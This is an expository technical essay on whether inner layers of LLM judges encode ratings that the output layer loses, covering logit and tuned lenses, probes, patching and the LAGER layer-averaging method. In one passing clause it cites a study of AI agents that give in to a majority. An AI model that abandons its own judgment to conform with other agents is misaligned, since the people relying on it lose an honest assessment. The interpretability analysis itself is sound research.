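# Do the middle layers of a transformer hold judgments that its output layer loses?

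## How a transformer arrives at a rating, and what "overwritten" could mean

LLM-as-a-judge means having a large language model (LLM) grade text. Given a question, an answer and an instruction such as "Score this answer from 1 to 5", the model replies with a digit. Developers use such ratings to compare AI systems, select training data and save on human raters. Here, a *judge* is a language model prompted to rate a text or choose the better of two, and its *verdict* is the digit, yes or no, or preferred answer it outputs.

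A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, sends the text through dozens of layers before it prints the digit, and anyone who has the model's weights can inspect the vectors that each layer produces. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that scores from inner layers can agree better with human ratings than the printed digit does. One possible explanation is that the middle layers hold a sound judgment which the late layers overwrite. But "overwritten" could describe at least three different events, and an experiment that detects one of them may miss the others.

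### From the prompt to the printed digit

Suppose the prompt contains a question, an answer and the scoring instruction, and ends with "Score:". The model first splits this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, over 250,000 in BLOOM). It then looks up a vector for each token. In Mistral-Small-24B, one of the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), each vector has 5,120 numbers and passes through 40 layers.

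A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the whole step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

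Here $h_\ell$ is the *hidden state*, the model's vector for one position at depth $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's update. Because of attention, the update also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The hidden states at a position therefore form a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the *residual stream*.

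The model produces its rating digit at the *score position*, which in the example is the final token of "Score:". The running sum there starts as little more than the vector for a colon, which contains no information about the answer being rated. Any information about the answer that affects the digit has to reach this position through attention.

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the vector, which means roughly that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$. This matrix has one column per vocabulary token, so that each token receives one number, its *logit*:

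$$z = \text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

The normalisation can affect ratings. If late layers add large updates unrelated to quality, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the vector, so a component that dominated at layer 20 may barely change the final logits.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The tokens that stand for points on the scale, here "1" to "5", are the *digit tokens*. Say their logits are −1, 0.5, 2, 1.8 and 0. Among the five digits, the probabilities are then about 0.02, 0.10, 0.45, 0.37 and 0.06. A judge that always emits its most probable token prints "3". One can also take the mean of the scale, weighted by these probabilities. This is the *expected score*,

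$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,P(s) \approx 3.34,$$

and it registers that "4" came a close second. If the judge writes out some reasoning before it scores, that reasoning becomes further text in front of the score position, and the steps are the same.

### Reading a layer before the end

The *logit lens* applies the model's own output stage to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The additive update shows why this can work at all. As Belrose and colleagues point out, one can write the final logits in terms of the hidden state at any layer, as $\text{Norm}(h_\ell + \text{all later updates})\,W_U$, and the logit lens simply sets the later updates to zero:

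$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

It needs access to the hidden states and output weights, but no training or labels. Applying it at the score position after layer 20 gives a logit for each of the five digits, and therefore a rating, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

The lens relies on layer 20 representing a "4" in the same way as the last layer does, and Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, and at most layers its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits from the model's final ones. By the same measure, Pythia 160M was only 0.0068 bits from the much larger Pythia 12B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often just the input token. A fixed tilt towards one digit would distort the absolute value of a lens rating more than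 the ranking of answers, so this fault probably affects a study that correlates lens scores with human ratings less than one that compares the digits themselves.

The *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues fitted these corrections on ordinary text, without human labels, to bring the prediction from layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Its training target is a weakness for this question, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the learned corrections may obscure intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output.

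A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a frozen model to predict a label, such as the rating a person gave. In the simplest case, it is $\hat{y} = w \cdot h_\ell + b$. A probe bypasses the model's output stage, so it can use any direction in the hidden state, including directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. But it needs labelled examples for training and held-out ones for testing.

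A probe, unlike the lenses, learns from human labels, so it may work out how to grade answers from information in the hidden state even if the model had formed no judgment of its own. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a probe's job is to estimate how much information a representation contains about a label, then learning the task and uncovering the information are the same thing, and one should use the strongest probe available. That position is consistent, but it doesn't settle whether the model had formed a judgment. A strong probe on a middle layer may show that the information needed for a good rating is present there without showing that the network had combined it.

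### Erased, unread or rounded off

A toy judge makes the possible losses easy to compare. Its scale has only the digits 2, 3 and 4, its hidden state has three entries $(q, c, u)$, and we ignore normalisation. The unembedding matrix gives "2" the logit $-q$, "3" the logit $c$ and "4" the logit $q$, so $u$ doesn't affect any digit's logit.

People rate a careful answer 4 and a careless one 2. In the middle of the network, the hidden state is $(2, 1, 0)$ for the careful answer and $(-2, 1, 0)$ for the careless one, so the logit lens yields "4" and "2", matching the human ratings. But the judge prints "3" for both. The table gives three last hidden states that would produce this result.

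| What happened | Last hidden state: careful answer | Last hidden state: careless answer | Printed digits | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| Unread | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −2) | 3 and 3 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| Rounded off | (0.9, 1, 0) | (−0.9, 1, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3.37 and 2.63 |

The judgment is *erased* if late layers cancel it. Here they add −2 to $q$ for the careful answer and +2 for the careless one, and the two states become identical. Since layers only add, a judgment written in the middle stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and appear to subtract what they read from it. They suggested that these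 components free up space in the residual stream. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies letter counting rather than evaluation, and uses the logit lens to locate where in the network the correct count is suppressed.

In the *unread* case the late layers have moved the judgment from $q$ to $u$, where no digit logit depends on it. Five digit tokens correspond to five columns of the unembedding matrix, so in a model with 5,120 entries per hidden state, at least 5,115 independent directions have no effect on the five products that give the digit logits. Nothing forces the model to clear those directions, and Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) note in *What do your logits know?* that residual connections tend to hinder compression. They asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer on whether a given object was in an image, then trained probes on the models'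 internals. From the best hidden state, the probes recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question had not mentioned. The logits for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that could alter the reply, such as noise in the image. Adding the logits of more tokens let the probes recover more of the detail the question had not asked about, as one would expect if the last hidden state had kept it in directions that do not affect the "yes" and "no" logits.

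The third possibility, *rounded off*, requires no fault in the hidden states or the unembedding matrix. The digit logits differ between the two answers, but "3" has the highest logit by a narrow margin both times, so the printed digit doesn't show the difference. Lai and colleagues give the example of a judge rating two replies, from 1 to 9, to a question about working more efficiently. One reply recommends a clear plan and priorities, the other coffee and more breaks. The reference scores are 7 and 5. The judge printed "7" for both, although its probabilities for the nine digits differed greatly between the two replies.

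Each kind of loss has a different remedy. The expected score undoes rounding using only the final logits. A probe on the last hidden state recovers an unread judgment, but it needs labels. Only an erased judgment requires going back to an earlier layer. A middle layer that outperforms the printed digit is therefore weak evidence of erasure. For a fair test, the middle layer has to outperform both the expected score and a probe at the last layer.

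The tuned lens suits this search badly because it is trained to match the model's final prediction at every layer. In the toy judge, that prediction is the same for both answers in both the erased and unread cases. A well-fitted tuned lens on the middle layer would therefore learn to ignore $q$ and output "3" for both, while the untrained logit lens gets both ratings right.

### What depth can add, and how far it can erase

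There is a general limit on what later layers can contribute. For any label $T$, such as a human rating, the mutual information $I(T;X)$ measures how much knowledge of $X$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. The data-processing inequality states that no function $f$ can increase it:

$$I(T;X) \geq I(T;f(X))$$

The hidden states of all positions at layer 30 are a function of those at layer 20, and ultimately of the prompt, so together they can hold no more information about the human rating than the prompt does. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT, an earlier language model, and concluded that its representations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They argued that layers differ in how easily a reader can extract the information, and called for a more formal definition of that ease.

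A single position can gain information from one layer to the next. The state at the score position after layer 20 depends on many positions at layer 19, so it can contain information that the same position lacked one layer earlier. At the bottom of the network, this state contains almost nothing about the answer, but it may contain a good summary once attention has brought in information from other positions. If probe accuracy at this position rises through the first half of the network, the rise may therefore reflect both this movement of information and computation that makes the information easier to read. Neither process gives the network as a whole any new information about the answer.

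Strict erasure is nearly impossible. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely leave a transformer with different hidden states at the last position. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and training by gradient descent. Such a transformer is an analytic function of its weights (a very smooth function, equal to its own power series), so two different prompts can produce exactly the same state only on a set of weights of measure zero, which training does not reach. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no identical states. Deliberate changes, such as coarsely rounding the numbers inside the model, can still merge states.

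Taken literally, then, the first row of the table should almost never occur. Two answers that differ by a word produce different last states, and from the exact last state one could in principle reconstruct the prompt, rerun the judge up to layer 20, and recover the middle state. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the difference. If the late layers cancel 95 per cent of $q$, the toy judge ends with $(0.1, 1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 1, 0)$, and with expected scores of 3.04 and 2.96. If the length or formatting of an answer also shifts the first entry by 0.5 in either direction, a small probe trained on a few hundred labels would have trouble finding the judgment. "Erased" can only sensibly mean that a stated kind of probe, trained on a stated amount of data, no longer recovers the judgment, though a stronger probe might.

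### Decoding, influence and use

The discussion so far concerns decodability, meaning that someone outside the model can predict the human preference from a hidden state. Probes test this. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish it from two further claims, which discussions of what a model "knows" tend to confuse with it. Causal influence means that changing the hidden state changes the emitted verdict. Experimenters test it by copying hidden states from one run into another, which is called *activation patching*, or by adding or removing a chosen direction. Causal use means that the judge relied on that information when it formed its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown decodability and causal influence, but they leave causal use open.

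A value can be decodable from a middle layer without influencing the output. This happens if the late layers of the toy judge cancel $q$, whatever its value. A probe or a lens on the middle layer then separates the careful answer from the careless one perfectly. But if we patch the middle state from the careless answer into the run on the careful one, the late layers cancel that value of $q$ too, and the output remains "3".

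A middle layer may also hold what decides the verdict in a form that later layers can already process but a given lens cannot yet translate into digits. Mukherjee and Sitaram offer this explanation for judges in which patching flips the verdict at an earlier layer than a lens can read it. Across 39 judges, they found almost no relation between how early a patch could flip a judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on that judge (rank correlation 0.06).

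Use is the hardest to establish, because a direction can pass both of the other tests and still be mostly irrelevant to the judge's own computation. Suppose the last hidden states are $(0.9, 1, 2)$ and $(-0.9, 1, -2)$, so that the judgment is present in $q$ and, more strongly, in $u$. A probe along the difference between them has a direction of about $(0.41, 0, 0.91)$, which lies mostly along $u$, and it decodes the preference without error. Adding one unit of that direction to the state of the careful answer raises $q$ from 0.9 to 1.31, and the judge now prints "4". The direction is decodable and influences the verdict, but only through its smaller component, $q$, since changing $u$ alone would have left the rating at "3".

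## Ratings read layer by layer with the model's own output matrix

With the logit lens, one can read a judge's rating at each layer and see where it agrees best with people. Lai and colleagues did this for two judges, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each. They wanted better scores from a frozen model, and the layer-by-layer curves led them to build LAGER, a method that combines digit logits from all layers.

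### Agreement with human ratings at each depth

The human ratings came from three collections, all on a scale from 1 to 5. FLASK supplied 2,001 entries under twelve rubrics, such as factuality, conciseness and logical correctness. Lai and colleagues took 2,000 items from HelpSteer, each pairing an answer with one criterion (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity). BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks, with rubrics specific to each item. The basic prompt contained the instruction, the answer, a description of what each score means, and a request for only the score.

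Lai and colleagues took the hidden state at the score position after each layer, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, and looked only at the digit tokens. They used the most probable digit as the layer's score in one analysis and the expected score in another. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these scores and the human ratings. It is 1 if both rank the answers identically, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be reversed. Because only the order matters, a layer whose expected scores all lie between 2.9 and 3.1 can still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

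When each layer's rating was taken to be its most probable digit, at least one inner layer agreed better with people than the last layer did, for both judges and on all three datasets. Lai and colleagues plotted the correlations between expected scores and human ratings for FLASK and HelpSteer. These were low or even negative in the bottom layers, peaked at about layers 20 to 30, and dropped at the very top. The last layer's expected score correlated only modestly with the human ratings, at 0.24 on FLASK and 0.30 on HelpSteer for Mistral, and at 0.39 and 0.46 for LLaMA.

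Each analysis uses the same kind of score at every layer, and the second uses the expected score, so rounding to a single digit cannot explain the drop in the second. But layers 20 to 30 of 32 make up most of the network's upper third, not its middle, and the correlation drops in the last few updates.

With 31 inner layers to choose from, the best one may well beat the last layer slightly by luck, since a correlation over 2,000 items varies by about 0.02 through sampling alone. Luck is a less likely explanation when a broad band of layers does well. Averaging the digit logits of all layers before taking the expected score raised Mistral's correlation by about 0.10 on both FLASK and HelpSteer, well beyond sampling error. For a third judge, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, the same average lowered the correlation on FLASK from 0.52 to 0.45. InternLM may still have a good inner layer, because the average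 includes the poor bottom layers, but its result is a reason not to generalise from two curves.

The best layer also differed between models and datasets, and Lai and colleagues call it hard to identify. Choosing a single inner layer therefore requires some human ratings, although applying the lens does not.

The curves for the most probable digit also have gaps. If a layer's top digit is "3" for every answer, the answers can't be ranked, so the correlation with the human ranking is undefined. The layer's digit probabilities may still differ between answers, and the expected score keeps those differences. This makes the expected score the better reading for low layers, though it has its own weakness in the top layers.

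### Does next-token prediction explain the drop?

Lai and colleagues also compared the hidden states at the score position. For each pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between the states and averaged it over items. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The states changed quickly from one layer to the next in the bottom layers, but stayed similar across a wide range of upper-middle layers. The top layer's states had low similarity even to those of the layers just below it.

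Lai and colleagues infer from the map and the curves that the top layer judges less well, "likely" because its focus on next-token prediction loses fine-grained evaluative information. In their NeurIPS slides, they say more mildly that the top layer "has judgment ability but may miss fine details".

The similarity map adds little support for this. In the toy judge of the previous section, whose hidden state is $(q, c, u)$ and whose digit logits ignore $u$, suppose a late layer turns $(2, 1, 0)$ into $(2, 1, 6)$. The cosine between the two states is 0.35, but the digit logits don't change. If the late layer instead erases the judgment and leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, the cosine is 0.45, which is higher than for the harmless update. A low cosine means that the state has changed direction, as expected of a layer that prepares the output, whether or not it damages the judgment.

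Next-token prediction also doesn't clearly explain the loss, because at the score position the next token *is* the rating. It isn't obvious why a layer that works only on predicting that token should lose information about which digit is right. Perhaps the late layers push the probabilities towards a single digit and so shrink the small differences between a weak 3 and a strong 3. The loss would then come from committing to one digit, but the curves alone don't show that this happens.

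Reward models partly test whether next-token prediction explains the decline in agreement, because they output a single score for an answer instead of a token. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a middle layer's correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than that of the reward model's own output. They report 0.055 for the final output and 0.355 for the best layer. If agreement also falls towards the end of a network that has no token to predict, next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because developers usually build reward models from language models that have already learned to predict text. Here too, choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates its measured advantage.

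### Were the inner states normalised?

Part of the top layer's distinctness could come from the procedure. The standard logit lens normalises every inner state as the model normalises its last one, and Mukherjee and Sitaram did so too. The formula in Lai and colleagues' paper is

$$\hat{z}_\ell = h_\ell\,W_U$$

for every layer, without any normalisation. It leaves the step out even for the last layer, where the model itself certainly performs it, so the formula may just be shorthand. Or the inner states may have gone into the matrix raw. That would be easy to do without noticing. For Llama and Mistral models, the widely used Transformers library from Hugging Face returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation and all the others before it. A researcher who multiplies each of them by $W_U$ then treats the last layer differently from the rest, and the paper doesn't settle whether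 this happened.

It matters more for some of the results than for others. Both judges use a normalisation of the form

$$\text{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

where $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$, and $g$ is a list of learned weights that multiply the entries one by one. Dividing by $\text{rms}(h)$ scales all five digit logits by the same positive factor. That can't change which digit comes out on top, so the curves for the most probable digit are safe from it.

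Rescaling the logits can change which answer has the higher expected score. Suppose two answers have logits of $(-4, 0, 6, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 6, 4, -4)$ for the digits 1 to 5. Their expected scores are 3.05 and 3.07, so the second ranks slightly higher. If all the logits are divided by ten, the scores become 3.17 and 2.92, and the first ranks clearly higher. When the logits are large, the expected score depends almost entirely on the two digits with the largest logits. When they are small, all five digits affect it substantially. If raw inner states give small logits and the normalised last state gives large ones, the inner layers may rank answers better merely because their probabilities are flatter.

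Normalising every layer wouldn't fully remove this problem, since the digit logits may still be smaller in the inner layers than at the top. A simple control would divide the last layer's logits by a range of constants before the softmax and check whether its correlation rises to match that of the inner layers. If it did, the last layer would still hold the better ranking, and the drop in the curve would be due to the scale of its logits.

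The weights $g$ stretch some entries of the hidden state relative to others, so leaving them out for the inner layers could also change the top digit there. It could lower the cosine similarity between the last state and its neighbours too, which dividing by $\text{rms}(h)$ alone cannot do. The drop may still be real, because inner layers also beat the last one in the curves for the most probable digit, which only $g$ can distort. But the size of the drop in the expected-score curves and the isolation of the top layer in the map remain uncertain until someone repeats the readings with the same normalisation at every layer.

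### When the digits appear

A more recent study, *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026), normalises every layer and covers two judges with closely related architectures. Themis is based on Llama-3-8B and Prometheus on Mistral-7B, and both have 32 layers. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert single errors into news summaries, such as a wrong name, a wrong tense or a negated statement, and kept the cases in which the judge's rating changed. They then applied the logit lens at the final input position and recorded the probability of each rating digit at every layer.

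The combined probability of the five digits stayed near zero up to about layer 22. It then rose steeply, fastest at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. These depths were the same for all eight types of error and for a second collection of news summaries. In the original Llama-3-8B, before it was trained as a judge, the rise came at layer 28.

Lai and colleagues found good correlations from about layer 20. If their two judges behave like Themis and Prometheus, the lens at that depth gives far more probability to other words than to any digit. Their method still produces a score because it compares the five digits only with one another. That score can carry information about quality, but it would reflect small differences in probability among five unlikely tokens, so it seems an overstatement to call it a rating that later layers overwrite.

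The two judges also differed in their last layers. In Themis, the probability of the rating for the faulty summary climbed towards 1 by the last layer. In Prometheus, it peaked at about 0.5 near layer 30 and then declined. This decline resembles the late drop in Lai and colleagues' results, but it is a decline in confidence. Vasava and Jiang didn't compare the layers with human ratings, and a judge can become less confident of a rating without becoming less accurate.

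They also caution that the lens can understate the digits' probability where the hidden states are rotated or scaled relative to the last layer's. The absence of digits below layer 22 may therefore be partly due to the lens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, uses a lens that tries to correct for this. Before normalising, it multiplies the hidden state by the average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one. Researchers can fit this matrix on ordinary text without any human ratings. Such a lens could help distinguish a judge's rating that hasn't formed from one that the plain lens can't read.

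In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) also project a judge's internal vectors onto its vocabulary. They stress that even a clear reading of this kind is only correlational.

### Where the untrained reading fails

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested single-answer scoring on two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 human-scored items each. They tested the best inner layer on held-out items, in case it had been chosen by luck. It beat the last layer for 52 per cent of 50 judges on Samiksha and 50 per cent of 44 judges on Pariksha, which is no better than chance.

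They don't think this contradicts Lai and colleagues, and point to differences between the studies, including that their own work mainly compares pairs of answers and uses adversarial items. But neither difference applies to these two benchmarks, where the judges scored ordinary answers one at a time. A simpler explanation is that the inner layers held no judgments close to people's for the later layers to lose. The judges' emitted scores had an average correlation with the human ones of −0.006 on Samiksha and 0.013 on Pariksha, and the best inner layers did no better, at −0.005 and 0.003. Because no layer agreed with people, these benchmarks can't show whether late layers spoil a good judgment.

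Mukherjee and Sitaram's results on LLMBar count more strongly against the idea that the middle layers hold a sound verdict. The adversarial part of LLMBar consists of pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. Across 50 judges, the verdicts matched the human label only 45.6 per cent of the time, after averaging over both orders of the two answers. Averaging the reading across all layers gave 46.1 per cent. They report that the untrained reading was wrong at every depth on these items.

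The judges and the logit lens both worked on the easy items, where the judges reached a median accuracy of 89 per cent and the lens found the verdict as early as the tuned lens did. On the adversarial items, accuracy for the judges taken together did not rise above chance at some depth and then fall, as it would be expected to if the middle layers had held the right verdict in a form that the output matrix can read and the late layers had overwritten it. A trained probe recovers the human preference from the same hidden states far more often, so those states did contain the information needed for a better verdict, but not along the directions that the output matrix reads.

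This also casts some doubt on what the inner layers tracked in Lai and colleagues' data. In ordinary collections, longer or more polished answers are often better, so a reading that followed such surface cues (features that can sway a verdict without bearing on quality) could agree quite well with human ratings. A layer that mostly responded to polish could do well on FLASK and still fall below chance on LLMBar. Lai and colleagues didn't check whether the inner layers keep their advantage after controlling for length.

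## How digit-token scores from different layers are weighted and combined

Because the best layer varies between judges and datasets, Lai and colleagues' method, LAGER, combines the digit logits from every layer into a single score. It doesn't change the model's weights or its printed digit, so a developer can run it alongside an ordinary judge if the hidden states are accessible. With an API that returns only the last layer's logits, a developer can compute the expected score but can't use the rest of the method.

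### One score from every layer's logits

For a judge with $L$ layers, LAGER works in four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the score position after every layer, together with $h_0$, the vector that enters the first layer. Multiply each of these $L+1$ vectors by the unembedding matrix and keep only the logits of the digit tokens, $z_\ell(s)$. A 32-layer judge with a scale from 1 to 5 yields 33 lists of five numbers.
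2. Multiply each list by a weight for its layer, $w_\ell$, and add the lists up:
$$\bar z(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_\ell(s)$$
3. Apply softmax to the summed logits of the digits alone, which gives a probability $P(s)$ for each point on the scale.
4. Take the expected score, $\sum_s s\,P(s)$.

The simplest weights are equal ones, $w_\ell = 1/(L+1)$, which need no human ratings. The alternative is to learn the $L+1$ weights from a small set of rated answers.

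To see what the averaging does, suppose a judge has three layers, ignoring $h_0$, and the only possible scores are 3, 4 and 5. The layers' logits for these digits are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 2). Averaging them gives (1, 2, 0.67), and softmax turns this into the probabilities in the fourth row of the table.

| Reading | P("3") | P("4") | P("5") | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 alone | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 3.42 |
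| Layer 2 alone | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 3.85 |
| Layer 3 alone (the last) | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 4.22 |
| Averaged logits | 0.225 | 0.613 | 0.162 | 3.94 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.315 | 0.538 | 0.147 | 3.83 |

The last layer alone leans from 4 towards 5, while the average leans slightly towards 3. The most probable digit is "4" in the last three rows, so comparing only the top digits would show no difference between those rows.

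### Adding logits or adding probabilities

The last row of the table comes from a variant that applies softmax at each layer first and then averages the probabilities. The two kinds of average behave differently because softmax exponentiates, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Within one layer, $\exp(z_\ell(s))$ is that layer's probability for the digit $s$ times a constant that is the same for all digits. The constants drop out when the final probabilities are scaled to add up to one, which leaves

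$$P(s) \propto \prod_{\ell} P_\ell(s)^{w_\ell}$$

Adding logits multiplies the layers' distributions. If the weights add up to one, the result is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Adding probabilities gives the arithmetic mean, so the expected score is the mean of the layers' expected scores: (3.42 + 3.85 + 4.22)/3 = 3.83.

Because one very small factor greatly reduces a product, the last layer's probability of only 0.035 for "3" pulls the geometric mean for "3" down to 0.225, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.315. A layer with large differences between its logits can also dominate a sum of logits, whereas its probabilities can never exceed one. Lai and colleagues prefer to add logits because, they argue, converting to probabilities first discards the layers' relative scale and gives unimportant layers too much influence.

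The results mostly favour combining logits rather than probabilities. With equal weights, averaging logits gave Mistral-7B a correlation with human ratings of 0.338 on FLASK and 0.401 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.306 and 0.358 for averaging probabilities. Results for InternLM3-8B were mixed, with logits ahead on FLASK (0.449 against 0.442) but behind on HelpSteer (0.426 against 0.445). With learned weights, logits did better for both judges on both datasets, by up to 0.09.

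This preference makes the doubt about normalisation in the previous section more important. If the last layer's logits are on a different scale from the others, its actual influence on the average differs from its assigned weight.

### What equal weights do to late updates

Equal weights sound neutral, but they treat the layers' updates very unequally. Write $u_k$ for the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is the sum of everything added so far:

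$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

The update $u_k$ is present in the state after layer $k$ and in every later one, which makes $L+1-k$ of the $L+1$ states. The average state is therefore

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{L+1-k}{L+1}\,u_k$$

Without normalisation, averaging the layers' logits gives the same result as computing logits from the average hidden state, because multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear. In a 32-layer judge, the update from layer 1 has a weight of 32/33 in that average, the one from layer 16 a little over half, the one from layer 30 only 3/33, and the last one 1/33. The model's own output gives every update full weight. Equal-weight LAGER is therefore closer to the ordinary last-layer reading with less weight on late updates than to a poll of 33 separate raters.

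Normalising every state would change the exact fractions. Each state would be divided by its RMS before averaging, so the weight on $u_k$ would be proportional to the sum of $1/\text{rms}(h_\ell)$ over layer $k$ and all later layers. If hidden states grow with depth, the last update would have even less weight relative to the first than it does without normalisation.

In the toy judge with the hidden state $(q, c, u)$, averaging the middle and final states recovers part of a judgment that late layers erase, without requiring us to know which layer held it. The middle state for the careful answer was $(2, 1, 0)$. Erasure reduced it to $(0, 1, 0)$ by the final layer, where the careful and careless answers both had an expected score of 3.00. The average of the two states is $(1, 1, 0)$, which gives the careful answer an expected score of 3.40, compared with 2.60 for the careless one after the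 same averaging.

Averaging has the same effect if the late layers move the judgment into a direction that doesn't affect the digit logits. The last state is then $(0, 1, 2)$ and the average is $(1, 1, 1)$, with the same scores of 3.40 and 2.60. A gain from averaging therefore doesn't show whether the late layers erased the judgment or moved it.

Giving late updates less weight helps only if they do the rating more harm than good. In Themis, one of the judges Vasava and Jiang examined, the digits' probability rose fastest at layer 26 of 32, and equal weights would count that layer's update at 7/33 of its full size. If a judge computes much of its rating that late, averaging weakens the most useful part of the computation along with the updates after it.

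For any choice of layer weights, the update of layer $k$ has a total weight of $w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_L$ in the combined score, so the layer weights determine how much each update counts. The ordinary output uses a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others.

### Learning the weights

To learn the weights, Lai and colleagues freeze the judge and minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log P_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (s_i^* - y_i)^2$$

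Here $B$ is a batch of rated answers, $y_i$ is the human rating of answer $i$, $P_i(y_i)$ is the probability that LAGER gives to that rating, and $s_i^*$ is LAGER's expected score. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The paper calls the second term mean absolute error, but its formula squares the error, so a two-point miss adds four times as much to that term as a one-point miss, instead of twice as much.

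Each term penalises errors that the other does not. The cross-entropy term on the left depends only on the probability of the right digit, so if a person gave a 4, this term is the same whether the remaining probability is on "5" or on "1". The squared error is larger when that probability is on "1". But the squared error would be zero for a judge that split its probability evenly between "1" and "5" on an answer that people rated 3, and the cross-entropy term would penalise that split heavily.

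Lai and colleagues trained the weights on 1,000 randomly chosen HelpSteer samples that didn't overlap with the test set. They used Adam, a standard optimiser, with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and batches of four, so one pass through the data took 250 steps. They made two passes for the Qwen2.5 models because some of these hadn't converged after one. They learned the weights once for each judge and reused them on every benchmark.

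The paper mentions no constraint on the weights, such as keeping them positive or making them add up to one, and it doesn't report the value of $\alpha$ or the learned weights. Those weights would be direct evidence about the role of depth, since they could show whether the well-correlated layers from 20 to 30 dominate the mix or whether the fit subtracts some layers from others. Equal weights in a 32-layer judge would each be about 0.03, and Adam can change a weight by about 0.01 per step, so negative weights are quite possible.

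Unconstrained weights also affect how peaked the digit probabilities are. Doubling all the weights doubles every summed logit and makes the probabilities more peaked without changing the mix of layers. The 1,000 ratings may thus have helped partly by setting the sharpness of the distribution, which can change the ranking of expected scores. A fair control would use the same ratings to fit a single multiplier for the last layer's logits. The ablation doesn't include this control, since every learned variant combines layers and the last-layer variants have no parameters to fit.

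One can also train the judge to express fine differences at its last layer. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, built a judge that grades steps in mathematical proofs from 1 to 5. Its training targets included fractional scores, since steps worth 3.6 and 4.4 would both round to 4. They computed the expected score from the last layer's digit logits and added its squared error to the usual text-prediction loss, so training changed the model rather than a set of layer weights. If a judge trained this way matched LAGER, that would suggest the late drop in agreement comes from how ordinary models are trained and doesn't occur in every judge. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

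### How much of the gain comes from inner layers?

Lai and colleagues compared four scores for each of six judges. The printed digit and the expected score use only the last layer. The other two scores combine all layers; one weights them equally and the other uses learned weights. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with human ratings on FLASK when the judge scored without writing out any reasoning.

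| Judge | Printed digit | Expected score, last layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.266 | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.423 | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.545 |
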